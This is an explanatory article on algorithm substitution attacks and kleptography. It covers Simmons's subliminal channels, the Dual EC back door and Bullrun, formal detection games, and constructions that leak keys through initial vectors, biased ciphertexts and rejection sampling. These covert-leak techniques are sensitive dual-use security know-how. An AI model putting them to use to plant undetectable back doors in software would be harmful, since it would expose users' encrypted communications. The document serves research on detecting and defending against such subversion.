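# Algorithm substitution attacks and subversion-resilient cryptography

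## Backdoored cryptography before and after 2013

An algorithm substitution attack replaces an honest cryptographic algorithm with a subverted one that leaks secrets while looking normal to its users. The adversary might be the software vendor, a chip manufacturer, an intelligence agency with influence over either, or an intruder who altered the code later. Subversion-resilient cryptography is the study of schemes and safeguards meant to protect users even when an adversary wrote or altered the program that encrypts for them.

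In *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) named the algorithm substitution attack. They considered a closed-source web browser whose encryption routine an agency has replaced with its own. Pages still load and the traffic looks properly encrypted, but anyone with the attacker's secret *subversion key* can read it. They argued that open-source software can also be subverted, because few experts review libraries as large as OpenSSL and a doctored compiler can add behaviour that the source code does not contain.

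### Keys, randomness and proofs

Encryption turns a message into a *ciphertext*, which only someone with the right key can turn back into the message. In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key. In public-key encryption, each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that user, and a secret key, which is needed to decrypt them. A *digital signature* also uses a public and a secret key. The owner computes the signature from the message and the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the owner signed that exact message.

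*Deterministic* encryption always produces the same ciphertext for the same key and message, so an eavesdropper can notice repetitions. *Randomised* encryption prevents this by mixing fresh random bits into each ciphertext. These bits often form an *initial vector*, a block of (say) 128 bits that the sender picks anew for each message and sends unencrypted with the ciphertext. A program can also avoid repetitions without randomness by storing a value, such as a counter, between messages. A *pseudorandom function* is a function with a secret key whose outputs look like independent random values to anyone who lacks the key.

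Designers usually support a modern scheme with a proof of security. The proof applies to the *specification*, the public description of the honest algorithm, and typically shows that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be infeasible. It assumes that the user's computer follows the specification and that the attacker does not know the key. A *subverted implementation*, the attacker's replacement for the specified algorithm, violates both assumptions. It has the key, which it needs to encrypt, and it produces the ciphertexts that the attacker will intercept. Bellare and colleagues concluded that a scheme's ordinary guarantees of privacy and authenticity help little against such an implementation. Bemmann, Berndt and colleagues, in *Subversion-Resilient Authenticated Encryption without Random Oracles*, likewise list deliberate covert channels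 among the attacks that standard security models omit.

### From subliminal channels to kleptography

The underlying technique came from arms control. In the early 1980s Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, was working on channels for verifying a nuclear test ban. The receiver had to know that the messages were genuine, and the host had to be able to decrypt them and confirm that they contained only the agreed data. Simmons retold the problem as a story about two prisoners in separate cells. The warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read every word. They agree, provided they can authenticate the letters, because they expect him to forge some. They then look for a way to hide their escape planning in letters that he reads and approves.

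Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed how a sender can hide a single bit from a warden who decrypts each message. Suppose each message has two valid ciphertexts that decrypt to the same text. The warden decrypts the one that arrives and finds only the innocent text. The receiver knows both encryption keys, encrypts the text each way to see which ciphertext the sender picked, and reads the choice as a 0 or a 1. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel*.

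Digital signatures offered far more room. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, the signer has a secret key u and picks a fresh random number r for each message m. From r the signer computes x = w^r, where w is a public number and the arithmetic is modulo a public prime p, and then finds the y that satisfies

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).

The signature is the pair (x, y). If the signer puts a hidden message in place of r, the signature still passes every public check, and a partner who knows u can solve the same equation for r to read the message. The hidden channel then carries as much information as the open one, but the partner could also use u to forge the signer's signatures. Simmons gave a second example, based on a signature scheme that John Pollard broke within a week of the conference, but the break did not invalidate the principle.

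From 1996, Adam Young and Moti Yung studied channels that a manufacturer builds into a device without the owner's knowledge, unlike the prisoners' channel, which both prisoners want. They named the subject *kleptography*. The owner sees only the device's inputs and outputs, and the outputs can look exactly like those of an honest device while leaking the owner's secret key to the manufacturer.

If every copy of a backdoored device contains the secret key needed to read the leaked data, a competent engineer who takes one apart can spy on all the customers too. Young and Yung therefore put the attacker's public key in the device. The device encrypts the user's secret under this key and hides the result in its output. Only the attacker has the matching secret key, so an engineer who dismantles the device may be able to prove the fraud but cannot read what other devices leak.

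Kleptography had limited influence for years, and Bellare and colleagues recall that some cryptographers dismissed it as far-fetched. They also cite a 2003 paper by Goh, Boneh, Pinkas and Golle that they found prophetic in hindsight. Goh and colleagues proposed that a server could send an encryption of the session key where the protocol calls for a random number, and warned that a government could persuade large vendors to ship such software without users noticing. Yeh (2025), in *SoK*, treats the kleptography of the 1990s and the substitution attacks of 2014 as two branches of one field, separated by a scandal over a random number generator.

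### The Dual EC generator

Computers draw their keys, initialization vectors and other random values from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long stream. Each request to the generator produces some output and changes its internal state. Anyone who learns the state can compute all later output until fresh randomness is added.

Dual EC, in full Dual_EC_DRBG, was one of four generators in a standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in June 2006. It works on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a point P to itself s times gives another point, sP. This is easy to compute, but on a well-chosen curve nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. Writing x( ) for the first coordinate of a point, and starting from a state s₀, the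 generator computes

- the next state, s₁ = x(s₀P);
- the output, r₁ = x(s₁Q), from which it drops the top 16 bits and releases the other 30 bytes.

Someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can recover the generator's next state from its output, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain in *Dual EC*. Thirty bytes of output leave 16 bits missing, so there are 65,536 possibilities to try, one of which gives the point s₁Q. Multiplying that point by d gives d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P, and the first coordinate of s₁P is the next state. A little more output shows which candidate is right.

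Finding d from P and Q alone is as hard as the problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography relies. But whoever generated the points could have known d by choosing a secret number first and multiplying one point by it to get the other. The number d therefore plays the same role as the secret key in Young and Yung's device. Someone who reads the standard can see that a back door is possible but cannot open it without d.

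People inside the standards process noticed the problem early. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson answered that it was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". He added that the National Security Agency (NSA) had rejected the idea of generating Q more transparently and had told him not to discuss it publicly. By January 2005 two employees of the company Certicom had found the attack. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a Certicom patent application with worked examples of the exploit was public from July 2006. Kelsey later reported that the NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but advised against doing so and certified only products that used the original ones.

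The wider profession learned of the problem in August 2007, when two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, gave a short talk at a cryptography conference. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they replaced Q with a point they had made themselves, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to determine the generator's state. They did not accuse NIST of planting a back door, and they said they did not know whether the designer had the secret number. They proposed two repairs, dropping many more bits from each output and generating a fresh random Q for each copy of the generator. NIST told critics it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number, or ever would, and kept the algorithm.

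Dual EC ran thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and Kristian Gjøsteen had told NIST in March 2006 that its output was measurably biased. By the end of 2007 academic cryptographers had dismissed it. Yet dozens of commercial products included it, and it was the default generator in RSA Security's widely used BSAFE library.

A revision in March 2007 had meanwhile made the back door more dependable. The 2006 version let a program mix extra input into the state between requests, which prevented an attacker who had seen only one 30-byte block from recovering the new state. The 2007 version added one more state update at the end of each request. This let the attacker recover the state at that point, although they still had to guess any extra input to predict later output. The change was officially meant to protect past output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point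 out that a simpler and faster change would have done that without helping the attacker.

Protocols expose only fragments of a generator's output, so the attack might not work against real traffic. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen tested it in 2014 with a larger team, on four libraries that implement TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. They did not have d, so they replaced the generator's points with their own. On a cluster of 16 processors, recovering the state took about three seconds at worst for one version of BSAFE, about an hour for the other, and between one and three hours for Microsoft's library. OpenSSL's version of Dual EC had a bug that made it fail its own self-test, so probably nobody had ever used it. After the team fixed the bug, the attack worked there too, and the amount of computation depended on how much of the extra input the attacker had to guess.

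### What the 2013 disclosures added

On 5 September 2013 The Guardian, the New York Times and ProPublica published a joint investigation based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Ball, Borger and colleagues, in *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, described a programme code-named Bullrun. They wrote that after NSA lost a public fight in the 1990s over the Clipper chip, which would have given the government a key to everyone's encryption, it pursued the same goal in secret. They reported that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness the two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007, and quoted one memo on how NSA had become the "sole editor" of the standard. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not discuss the standard in its reply, but said that the agencies would be failing at their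 job if they did not try to counter their adversaries' encryption.

One of the documents, NSA's *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), is public. It is a budget request for $254.9 million for activities that include inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards for public-key technologies. The agency wrote that "to the consumer and other adversaries, however, the systems' security remains intact". Young and Yung had put a public key in their device to get this same property. The request does not mention Dual EC.

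In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. NIST had already advised against using the generator. In April 2014 NIST removed it from its draft revised guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). The final version also omitted it.

There is firm evidence that NSA ran a programme to weaken commercial cryptography, supplied the points in Dual EC, and discouraged discussion of where they came from. Anyone who knows d can exploit the generator. The evidence that NSA kept d is strong but indirect, because nobody has published d or any traffic that NSA decrypted with it. Baez, Bartlett and colleagues (2015), a group of mathematicians and cryptographers, called the evidence for a back door overwhelming. They were answering an article by Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research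 director, and noted that he never directly denied the back door. Their strongest argument is that the design makes no mathematical sense for any other purpose. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and that others were free to choose their own points. His account is hard to reconcile with the certification rule.

Much less is known about other targets. The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016) reported that no document in the Snowden archive identifies even most of the encryption standards the agencies had targeted. It restored a passage about "the two leading encryption chips" that the New York Times had blacked out. The passage contains hints about which chips these were, but no proof.

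Dual EC is also an awkward example of a substitution attack, because the suspect points are part of the specification. An implementation that follows the standard exactly contains the back door, so comparing the two would reveal no difference. An incident at Juniper Networks is a closer example, because somebody replaced part of a working product with a version that leaked. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in the operating system of its VPN routers, which encrypt traffic between an organisation's sites. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, traced the more sophisticated of the resulting flaws to a change in one of the Dual EC points, which allowed an eavesdropper to decrypt the traffic passively.

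Bellare and colleagues wrote before that discovery, motivated by the Snowden reports. They thought substitution attacks might already be under way, "possibly on a massive scale". But they did not know whether such attacks were used in the surveillance of TLS traffic, and said they had no empirical evidence of it. They hoped other researchers would look for that evidence, and they studied which encryption schemes an attacker could subvert without being caught.

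## How a substitution attack is defined

Bellare and colleagues wanted to find out which schemes an attacker can subvert unnoticed, so they first had to define a subversion and what it means for one to succeed or be detected. Their definitions covered only attacks on the privacy of symmetric encryption. Later researchers have extended the definitions to other kinds of cryptography and disputed several details, but most still build on the same model.

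### The scheme and its replacement

An honest encryption scheme consists of a set of keys, an encryption algorithm E and a decryption algorithm D. E takes the user's key K, a message and any public data that travels with it, and returns a ciphertext. If the scheme is *stateful*, E also reads and updates a stored value, such as a counter. The model assumes this scheme is sound. Carnemolla and Di Raimondo (2024), in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks on Symmetric Encryption*, start from a scheme that experts have examined and found secure on paper, and ask what can go wrong when it is implemented. Dual EC therefore falls outside the model, because its specification is itself suspect.

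The attacker replaces E with a subverted algorithm, Ẽ, which takes the same inputs as E plus a public label for the user, such as an IP address, and the subversion key K̃. The attacker picks K̃ at random and builds it into the code. The attacker then runs a recovery algorithm on K̃ and intercepted ciphertexts to try to recover the messages. Some recovery algorithms need only one ciphertext, while others need many because each ciphertext leaks only a little of the user's key. Users still decrypt with D.

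The attacker wants software that leaks to one party and looks normal to everyone else. Armour and Poettering (2022), in *Algorithm substitution attacks against receivers*, explain that the subversion key makes both possible, because only someone who has it can use the leak. They add that if a subversion is undetectable and nobody knows its key, the scheme keeps all its original security guarantees. But this holds only while the key stays secret, and anyone who reverse-engineers the software may find it.

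### Why ciphertexts must still decrypt

If Ẽ could output anything, the attack would be easy. Ẽ could encrypt K under K̃ and put the result into the ciphertext, and the attacker would use K̃ to recover K. But users would notice, because their ciphertexts would no longer decrypt normally. Carnemolla and Di Raimondo point out that some people may still be running honest copies of the program, so those copies must also be able to decrypt subverted ciphertexts.

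Bellare and colleagues therefore require *decryptability*: a recipient who has only K and the ordinary algorithm D must recover every message in any sequence encrypted with Ẽ. They considered this the minimum an attacker would need to avoid detection. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, objected that a real attacker could tolerate failures too rare for anyone to notice.

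A subversion can satisfy decryptability and still be easy to spot. Suppose the honest scheme sends a random initialization vector with each ciphertext, and the subverted version always sets the last bit of it to 0. Every message still decrypts, but anyone who looks at a few dozen ciphertexts will see the pattern.

### The detection game

Cryptographers often define security as a game with a score. In the detection game, the player is a tester who represents all the users trying to find out whether their software has been subverted.

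1. A referee flips a fair coin and picks a random subversion key, and shows the tester neither.
2. The tester sets up as many users as they like and receives each user's secret key.
3. The tester submits messages of their choice on behalf of these users. If the coin came up heads, the referee encrypts all of them with E. If it came up tails, the referee uses Ẽ.
4. The tester examines the ciphertexts and guesses how the coin fell.

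The tester never sees the code. Their score, the *advantage*, is

2 Pr[correct guess] − 1.

A tester who guesses at random is right half the time and has an advantage of 0, while one who is always right has an advantage of 1. Against the subversion that fixes the last bit, a tester could ask for one ciphertext and guess "subverted" if its initial vector ends in 0. That guess is always right when the software is subverted and right half the time when it is honest, so the tester is right with probability 0.75 overall and has an advantage of 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. A tester who asks for ten ciphertexts, and guesses "subverted" only if all ten vectors end in 0, wrongly guesses "subverted" for honest software once in 1,024 times, which raises the advantage to about 0.999.

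A subversion is *undetectable* if every practical test has a negligible advantage against it. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the key length as that length grows.

The game has many users because a subversion that no single user can detect may still be detectable when users compare ciphertexts. Suppose Ẽ computes one random-looking value from K̃ and uses it as the first initial vector for every user. A single user would notice nothing, but two users who compared their first ciphertexts would find the same vector in both.

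### The surveillance game

The surveillance game has the same coin, choice of messages and score, but the attacker plays it. The attacker receives the subversion key but never sees the users' keys.

| | Detection game | Surveillance game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Users testing their software | The attacker |
| Has | The users' keys | The subversion key |
| Lacks | The subversion key | The users' keys |
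| Negligible advantage means | Users cannot notice the subversion | The subversion is useless to the attacker |

The attacker wins by telling subverted ciphertexts from honest ones, even without reading any messages. Bellare and colleagues made winning this easy so that a scheme that defeats the attacker gives its users a strong guarantee. An attacker who could read subverted messages could also win, by submitting a message and running the recovery algorithm on the ciphertext. Recovering the message would show that the software was subverted, because an honest scheme keeps its messages private. So if no attacker can win, no attacker can read the messages.

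The reverse does not hold, because the subversion that fixes the last bit leaks nothing about keys or messages, yet the attacker can recognise it as easily as the tester can. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2017) called the model very weak, because the attacker's formal goal is only to distinguish ciphertexts, while most of the attacks in the 2014 paper recover the key. That criticism is fair if the game is used to measure how much damage an attack does, but the game is a cautious test of a defence, which must prevent even distinguishing.

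The decryptability condition is needed here too. Carnemolla and Di Raimondo consider a subversion that appends a 0 to every ciphertext. The attacker would always recognise it, whatever the scheme, so without the condition no scheme could count as secure.

### What attackers and defenders have to prove

To show that a scheme resists substitution attacks, its designer must prove that the attacker's advantage in the surveillance game is small for every subversion that satisfies decryptability and for every strategy. A proof against a few known subversions would not protect users, because they cannot know which one the attacker will write. A single subversion is enough to show that a scheme is vulnerable, provided that it gives the attacker something useful and that no practical test in the detection game can expose it. It must evade every practical test because the attacker cannot know which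 ones users will run.

Bellare and colleagues do not treat a large detection advantage as protection because, even if a good test exists, users probably would not know what to look for and may never run it. A negligible advantage is more informative, because it means users can find the subversion only by examining the code or using evidence outside the model.

### What the model leaves out

The model covers only the content of the ciphertexts. A subverted program could also leak a key through tiny delays between them, and Bellare and colleagues note that researchers had already used timing to infer what people typed over SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The model also ignores evidence that could help users detect an attack. Carnemolla and Di Raimondo list several kinds, including how long encryption takes, how often the program requests random numbers from the system, and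 anything learned by reverse-engineering the code. A scheme that is secure in the model can therefore still leak, and users can still catch an attack that is undetectable in the model. Timing might well expose some published attacks. The most general of the 2014 attacks makes encryption take at least seven times as long, according to a comparison by Hodges and Stebila (2021) in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks*.

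Attackers can also exploit the surrounding protocol. Goh and colleagues had already proposed hiding the session key in a *nonce*, a random number used once. Subverted software could also use a nonce to reveal the internal state of a backdoored random number generator. Bellare and colleagues left such attacks out of their model because it fits an agency that subverts a cryptographic library without targeting any particular protocol. They also argued that blocking one route would push attackers towards others that might suit them less. In *(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption Against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration*, Colombo and Vizár consider an attacker who both subverts the encryption and steals key material, threats that earlier work had studied separately.

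### Resets, chosen keys and reverse engineering

A subverted program may store information between messages even if the honest scheme does not, for example to keep track of which part of the key to leak next. In the 2014 game, the tester cannot see or interfere with this information. In practice, however, computers reboot, and an administrator can copy a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and run it twice from the same point. A subverted program might then produce the same supposedly random output twice.

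Bellare, Jaeger and Kane's *Mass-surveillance without the State* (2015) introduced a stricter standard, *strong undetectability*. As Carnemolla and Di Raimondo describe it, the tester chooses the key for each encryption, sees what the program has stored afterwards and can erase it at any time. If the honest scheme stores nothing, anything the program stores reveals the subversion.

The same paper replaced the surveillance game with a *key-recovery* game, in which the attacker has the subversion key, sees encryptions of messages they did not choose, and must work out the user's key. An attack that succeeds is plainly harmful, but a scheme that only prevents key recovery gives a weaker guarantee, since it might still leak messages.

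Hodges and Stebila proposed a standard between those of 2014 and 2015. Their tester can return the program to any earlier state but cannot read what it has stored. They applied this standard to a published attack on the Digital Signature Algorithm. The attack's designers had shown that it stays undetected when the program is reset to its starting state. The tester asks for two signatures on the same message, returns the program to its state after the first, and asks for another. The subverted program repeats the second signature exactly, which an unmodified program would almost never do. Two other published attacks can also be detected with resets.

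Hodges and Stebila proved that the most general of the 2014 attacks remains undetectable even when the tester can reset the algorithm to any earlier state. The 2014 paper had said that resets would help a tester, but apparently not enough to expose the attack, whereas the 2015 paper said that a reset would lead to detection. Hodges and Stebila asked why the field had so quickly judged attacks that store information to be inferior, and urged researchers to say which resets their models allow.

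Armour and Poettering also let testers choose the keys. The 2014 game draws keys at random, which they call "a rather severe limitation" because a code auditor can feed a program any key. Their definition covers subverted key generation and subverted receivers as well as subverted senders, each with its own detection game. They proved that a tester who faces all three subversions at once has an advantage no greater than the sum of the advantages in the separate games.

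Other definitions consider someone who extracts the embedded key from the subverted code. Hodges and Stebila, like Young and Yung, have the attacker read the leak with a different key from the one in the program. In their stricter version, even a tester who has the embedded key cannot detect the subversion. A looser version allows such a tester to detect the subversion but not exploit it, which they argue is often enough for an attacker who mainly wants to stop rivals from using it.

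Bellare, Riepel and Shea (2025), in *Public-Algorithm Substitution Attacks*, call a similar requirement *exclusivity*. They study algorithms that contain no secret key, such as signature verification, so the attacker aims to control the output rather than steal a key. Exclusivity means that an outsider who has the code of both the honest and the subverted algorithm, and has seen the attacker use the back door, still cannot find a new input on which the two differ. It implies undetectability, because a tester would have to find such an input to tell the algorithms apart.

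By 2025, a successful attack could mean distinguishing ciphertexts, recovering a key or controlling the output of a public algorithm. Yeh proposed a generalised definition to cover all attackers' goals, and classified earlier attacks as strong or weak according to their structure and undetectability.

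## How random choices leak a key

To get past the tester in the detection game, an attacker needs some part of the ciphertext that can vary without looking wrong. Randomised encryption provides one. Suppose the specification requires the program to pick a fresh, random 128-bit initial vector for each message. An honest program is equally likely to produce any of the 2^128 possible vectors, so no single vector looks suspicious. A subverted program can choose the vector by a different rule, and anyone who knows the rule can learn something from the choice.

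Bellare and colleagues called this the "danger of choice". A specification may require uniformly random bits, but no one can tell from the outputs whether the program used them. Features other than randomness can also give a program free choice. For example, if a scheme lets the sender vary the amount of padding in each message, a subverted program can use that amount to leak the key. Simmons's prisoner could hide one bit per letter by choosing between two valid ciphertexts, and a random 128-bit vector can hide far more.

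A tester who looks for patterns will catch an attacker who always sets the last bit to 0. The attacker can avoid this by encrypting the hidden information first, because the output of a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key.

### Replacing the initial vector

Many common encryption schemes send the initial vector unencrypted or in a form that anyone can recover from the ciphertext. They use it with a *block cipher*, a keyed function that turns a block of, say, 128 bits into another of the same length and can be reversed with the key. Bellare and colleagues described two attacks on these schemes that extend an earlier proposal by Goh and colleagues to hide a session key in a nonce.

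In the simpler attack, the subverted program encrypts the user's key K with a block cipher under the subversion key K̃ and uses the result as the initial vector of the first message. It picks all later vectors at random. An attacker who intercepts the first ciphertext can decrypt the vector to get K, then read that message and every later one. The recipient notices nothing, because the ordinary decryption algorithm accepts any vector.

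The tester in the detection game has K and may even suspect this exact attack. But to confirm it, they would have to check whether the vector is the encryption of K under K̃, and they do not have K̃. Bellare and colleagues proved that no practical test can detect the attack unless the block cipher is weak, by showing how to turn a successful test into an attack on the cipher. Suppose a sealed box contains either the cipher, with an unknown key, or a random function. To find out which, someone can feed users' keys into the box, use the outputs as initial vectors for ciphertexts, and run the test on those ciphertexts. If the test can tell subverted ciphertexts from honest ones, it can also tell the cipher from a random function, which experts believe is infeasible for a good cipher.

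For q users and vectors of n bits, the tester's advantage is at most

q²/2^n + (the best advantage against the cipher).

The first term covers the chance that two users have the same key, in which case their first vectors would match. With a million users and 128-bit vectors, this term is about 3 × 10^−27.

The attack has two practical weaknesses. The attacker must intercept the first ciphertext, and the program must store a record that it has already sent the key. If a restart erases that record, the program sends the same vector again. A user could notice the repeat, but might blame a faulty random number generator.

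The second attack needs no memory. For each message, the program picks a random position in the user's key and builds a block from the key bit at that position, the position itself, and random filler. It encrypts the block under K̃ and uses the result as the initial vector. For a 128-bit key and a 128-bit vector, the block contains 1 key bit, 7 bits for the position, and 120 bits of filler. The attacker therefore learns one bit of the key and its position from each ciphertext.

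Because the program picks positions at random, some come up several times before others come up at all. Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem, after people who buy packets at random until they have one of every coupon. Bellare and colleagues estimated that an attacker needs around k ln k ciphertexts for a key of k bits, or about 620 for 128 bits. The exact average, for which Armour and Poettering (2019), in *Substitution Attacks against Message Authentication*, give the general formula, is

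k(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k),

which comes to about 695. The difference hardly matters to the attacker. After 620 ciphertexts they lack one key bit on average, and they can try both values for it.

The filler makes the vectors unlikely to repeat. Two vectors match only if the program picks the same key bit, position and filler twice, so the first term of the bound becomes q²/2^120, where q now counts ciphertexts. Even after a trillion ciphertexts, this term is less than one in a trillion. A restart does not expose the attack as long as the program gets fresh random bits afterwards. The program could also leak several key bits per ciphertext, but that would leave less room for filler and weaken the bound.

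### Biasing the ciphertext

Some schemes hide the initial vector, for example by encrypting it, so an attacker cannot read it from the ciphertext. For these schemes, Bellare and colleagues devised the *biased-ciphertext attack*, which treats the encryption algorithm as a black box and controls only the random bits it uses, which cryptographers call its *coins*.

The attacker builds into the subverted program a pseudorandom function that uses K̃ to label every possible ciphertext 0 or 1. To leak a key bit, the program picks its coins at random from those that produce a ciphertext whose label equals that bit. The attacker intercepts the ciphertext and computes its label to recover the bit. The program uses a counter to track which key bit comes next, so a 128-bit key leaks in 128 messages. The attack works whatever messages the user encrypts.

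The attack fails if every available ciphertext has the wrong label. If the coins have d possible values, each leading to a different ciphertext, this happens with probability 1/2^d for each key bit. The chance of an error anywhere in a k-bit key is therefore at most k/2^d. The number d doubles with each additional random bit. Seven random bits give d = 128, so for a 128-bit key the chance of an error is at most 128/2^128, or 2^−121. Randomised schemes typically use 96 to 128 random bits.

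For any given message, this attack rules out about half of the ciphertexts the program could otherwise produce. It seems that a tester with the user's key should notice this, because they can decrypt each ciphertext and work out which key bit the program would be leaking at that point.

A toy scheme with four possible coins, and so four possible ciphertexts per message, shows why a tester without K̃ cannot detect the bias. Suppose the ciphertexts' labels are 0, 1, 1, 0 and the next key bit is 1. The program picks the second or third ciphertext at random. Someone who has K̃ can compute the labels and see that the program avoided the other two. The tester knows that the program picks a ciphertext labelled 1, but not which ones those are. To the tester, all 16 ways of labelling the four ciphertexts are equally likely, and each ciphertext is labelled 1 in half of them, so the program is equally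 likely to pick any of the four.

The program leaves a trace only because all four labels are sometimes 0, which gives it nothing to pick. This happens with probability 1/16, so the program picks each coin with probability (1 − 1/16)/4 instead of 1/4. In general, the probability is (1 − 1/2^d)/d instead of 1/d, and the two distributions differ by only 1/2^d.

The tester might still hope to find a pattern by collecting many ciphertexts. To prevent this, the labels also depend on the counter and on a public identifier for the user, so the program uses a fresh set of labels for each message. The evidence from q ciphertexts then adds up to an advantage of at most

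q/2^d + (the best advantage against the pseudorandom function).

With 128 possible coins and a trillion ciphertexts, the first term is about 3 × 10^−27. The second term accounts for the possibility that someone without K̃ could tell the labels from truly random ones, and it is negligible if the function is secure.

Seven random bits are enough only while the counter keeps advancing. If a tester could repeatedly reset the program to the same earlier state and encrypt the same message, the labels would stay the same. With 128 possible coin values, the tester would see only about 64 different ciphertexts, while an honest program would eventually produce all 128. With 2^128 possible values, even half of the ciphertexts would be far more than anyone could collect, so this kind of test would find nothing.

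The proof is also restricted to schemes in which different coins always produce different ciphertexts, or in which every ciphertext comes from the same number of coins. Most common randomised schemes qualify, but a designer might have hoped to escape the attack by using one that does not.

### Leaking without memory

Bellare and colleagues ended that hope in the 2015 paper that introduced strong undetectability. Their attack is strongly undetectable, works on all randomised symmetric encryption schemes, and stores nothing between messages.

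They got rid of the counter by choosing the position of the leaked bit at random, as in the memoryless attack on initial vectors. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective*, by Berndt and Liśkiewicz, gives a closely related construction in which the secret function assigns each ciphertext a position in the key and a bit. The program encrypts the message repeatedly with fresh randomness until it finds a ciphertext whose bit matches the key at the assigned position, or reaches a fixed number of attempts. The attacker applies the same function to the ciphertexts they intercept and can fill in the key in any order, so missing some of the traffic only delays them.

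The attacker again has to collect every position. If they intercept k(ln k + β) ciphertexts, the chance that a position is still missing is about e^−β. For a 128-bit key and β = 10, they intercept about 1,900 ciphertexts, and the chance of a missing position is less than one in 20,000.

This attack needs more randomness than the one with a counter. Berndt and Liśkiewicz measure randomness by *min-entropy*. An algorithm has H bits of min-entropy if its most likely output has probability 1/2^H. Their bound on the tester's advantage contains a term proportional to k^4/2^H. For a 128-bit key and 128 bits of min-entropy, this term is 2^−100, apart from a constant factor. With 7 bits of min-entropy it is far above 1, so the bound gives no guarantee. Without a counter, the labels stay the same whenever the tester repeats a message under the same key, so the program must have so many possible ciphertexts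 that the tester can't notice the missing ones.

### Steganography under another name

Steganography means hiding a message inside innocent-looking communication so that an observer does not suspect it is there. In the standard theoretical model, an encoder and a decoder share a secret key and communicate over a channel that normally carries innocent documents. The encoder sends documents that contain a hidden message, and a warden tries to tell them from ordinary ones.

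The parts of this model correspond closely to those of a substitution attack.

| Steganography | Substitution attack |
|---|---|
| Encoder | Subverted program |
| Decoder | Attacker |
| Shared secret key | Subversion key |
| Innocent documents | Honest ciphertexts |
| Hidden message | The user's key |
| Warden | Tester |

Researchers had long noticed that substitution attacks resemble steganography. Berndt and Liśkiewicz proved that an undetectable and reliable substitution attack on a symmetric encryption scheme exists if and only if a secure and reliable steganographic system exists for the channel the scheme defines.

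To turn a steganographic system into an attack, the subverted program runs the system's encoder. Whenever the encoder needs a sample of an innocent document, the program gives it an honest encryption of the user's message. If a tester could detect the attack, a warden could use the same test to detect the hidden communication. Conversely, an attack can be turned into a steganographic system if the encoder also acts as the user. The encoder sends a random encryption key, then a series of random messages, and finally subverted ciphertexts of those messages, which carry the hidden text.

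The theorem let Berndt and Liśkiewicz apply results that steganographers already had. *Rejection sampling*, which goes back to an idea of Anderson's, means drawing documents until one encodes the right bit. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn had proved this method secure against any warden with realistic computing power. The biased-ciphertext attack uses the same principle.

Results from steganography also limit how many bits such attacks can leak per ciphertext. Berndt and Liśkiewicz call an attack *universal* if it works on any sufficiently random encryption scheme without using the scheme's internal structure. Such an attack can run the encryption algorithm on inputs and coins of its choice, but it must output one of the resulting ciphertexts. To hide t bits in one ciphertext by rejection sampling, it needs about 2^t attempts on average. They proved that no universal attack can do substantially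 better, and that the number of bits per ciphertext can grow only with the logarithm of the key length.

The proof uses encryption schemes that attach a digital signature to every ciphertext. An attack that leaked faster would sometimes have to output a ciphertext that the encryption algorithm had not produced, and making it valid would require forging a signature. The limit does not apply to attacks tailored to a particular scheme. For example, replacing the initial vector can leak all 128 bits of a key at once, because the attacker knows where the vector is and can put any value there.

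### What black-box testing cannot rule out

A program can use rejection sampling to leak a secret whenever it holds one, generates its own random bits and produces outputs that other people see. Berndt and Liśkiewicz therefore extended their result from symmetric encryption to randomised algorithms in general, including digital signature schemes.

Their result applies to any efficient randomised algorithm that handles a secret and whose outputs have enough min-entropy. If secure pseudorandom functions exist, every such algorithm has a subverted version whose outputs gradually reveal the secret to the attacker. No efficient tester who only chooses inputs and examines outputs can tell this version from the honest one with more than negligible advantage, even by running as many tests as is practical.

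Black-box testing alone therefore cannot protect an algorithm with enough unchecked randomness. If testers could supply the coins and be sure that the program used them, they could compare each output with the one the specification prescribes. But they have no such assurance when a program generates its own coins, and a subverted program could use the supplied coins during the test and ignore them later.

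Berndt and Liśkiewicz also proved a converse for deterministic algorithms, which have only one correct output for each input. An attack that reliably leaks a secret through those outputs has to change some of them, and a tester can detect the change by comparing them with the specification. The proof assumes that the attack must work whatever inputs the user supplies, so it does not cover a program that misbehaves only on an *input trigger*, a secret input that the attacker chose in advance and that a tester has almost no chance of guessing.

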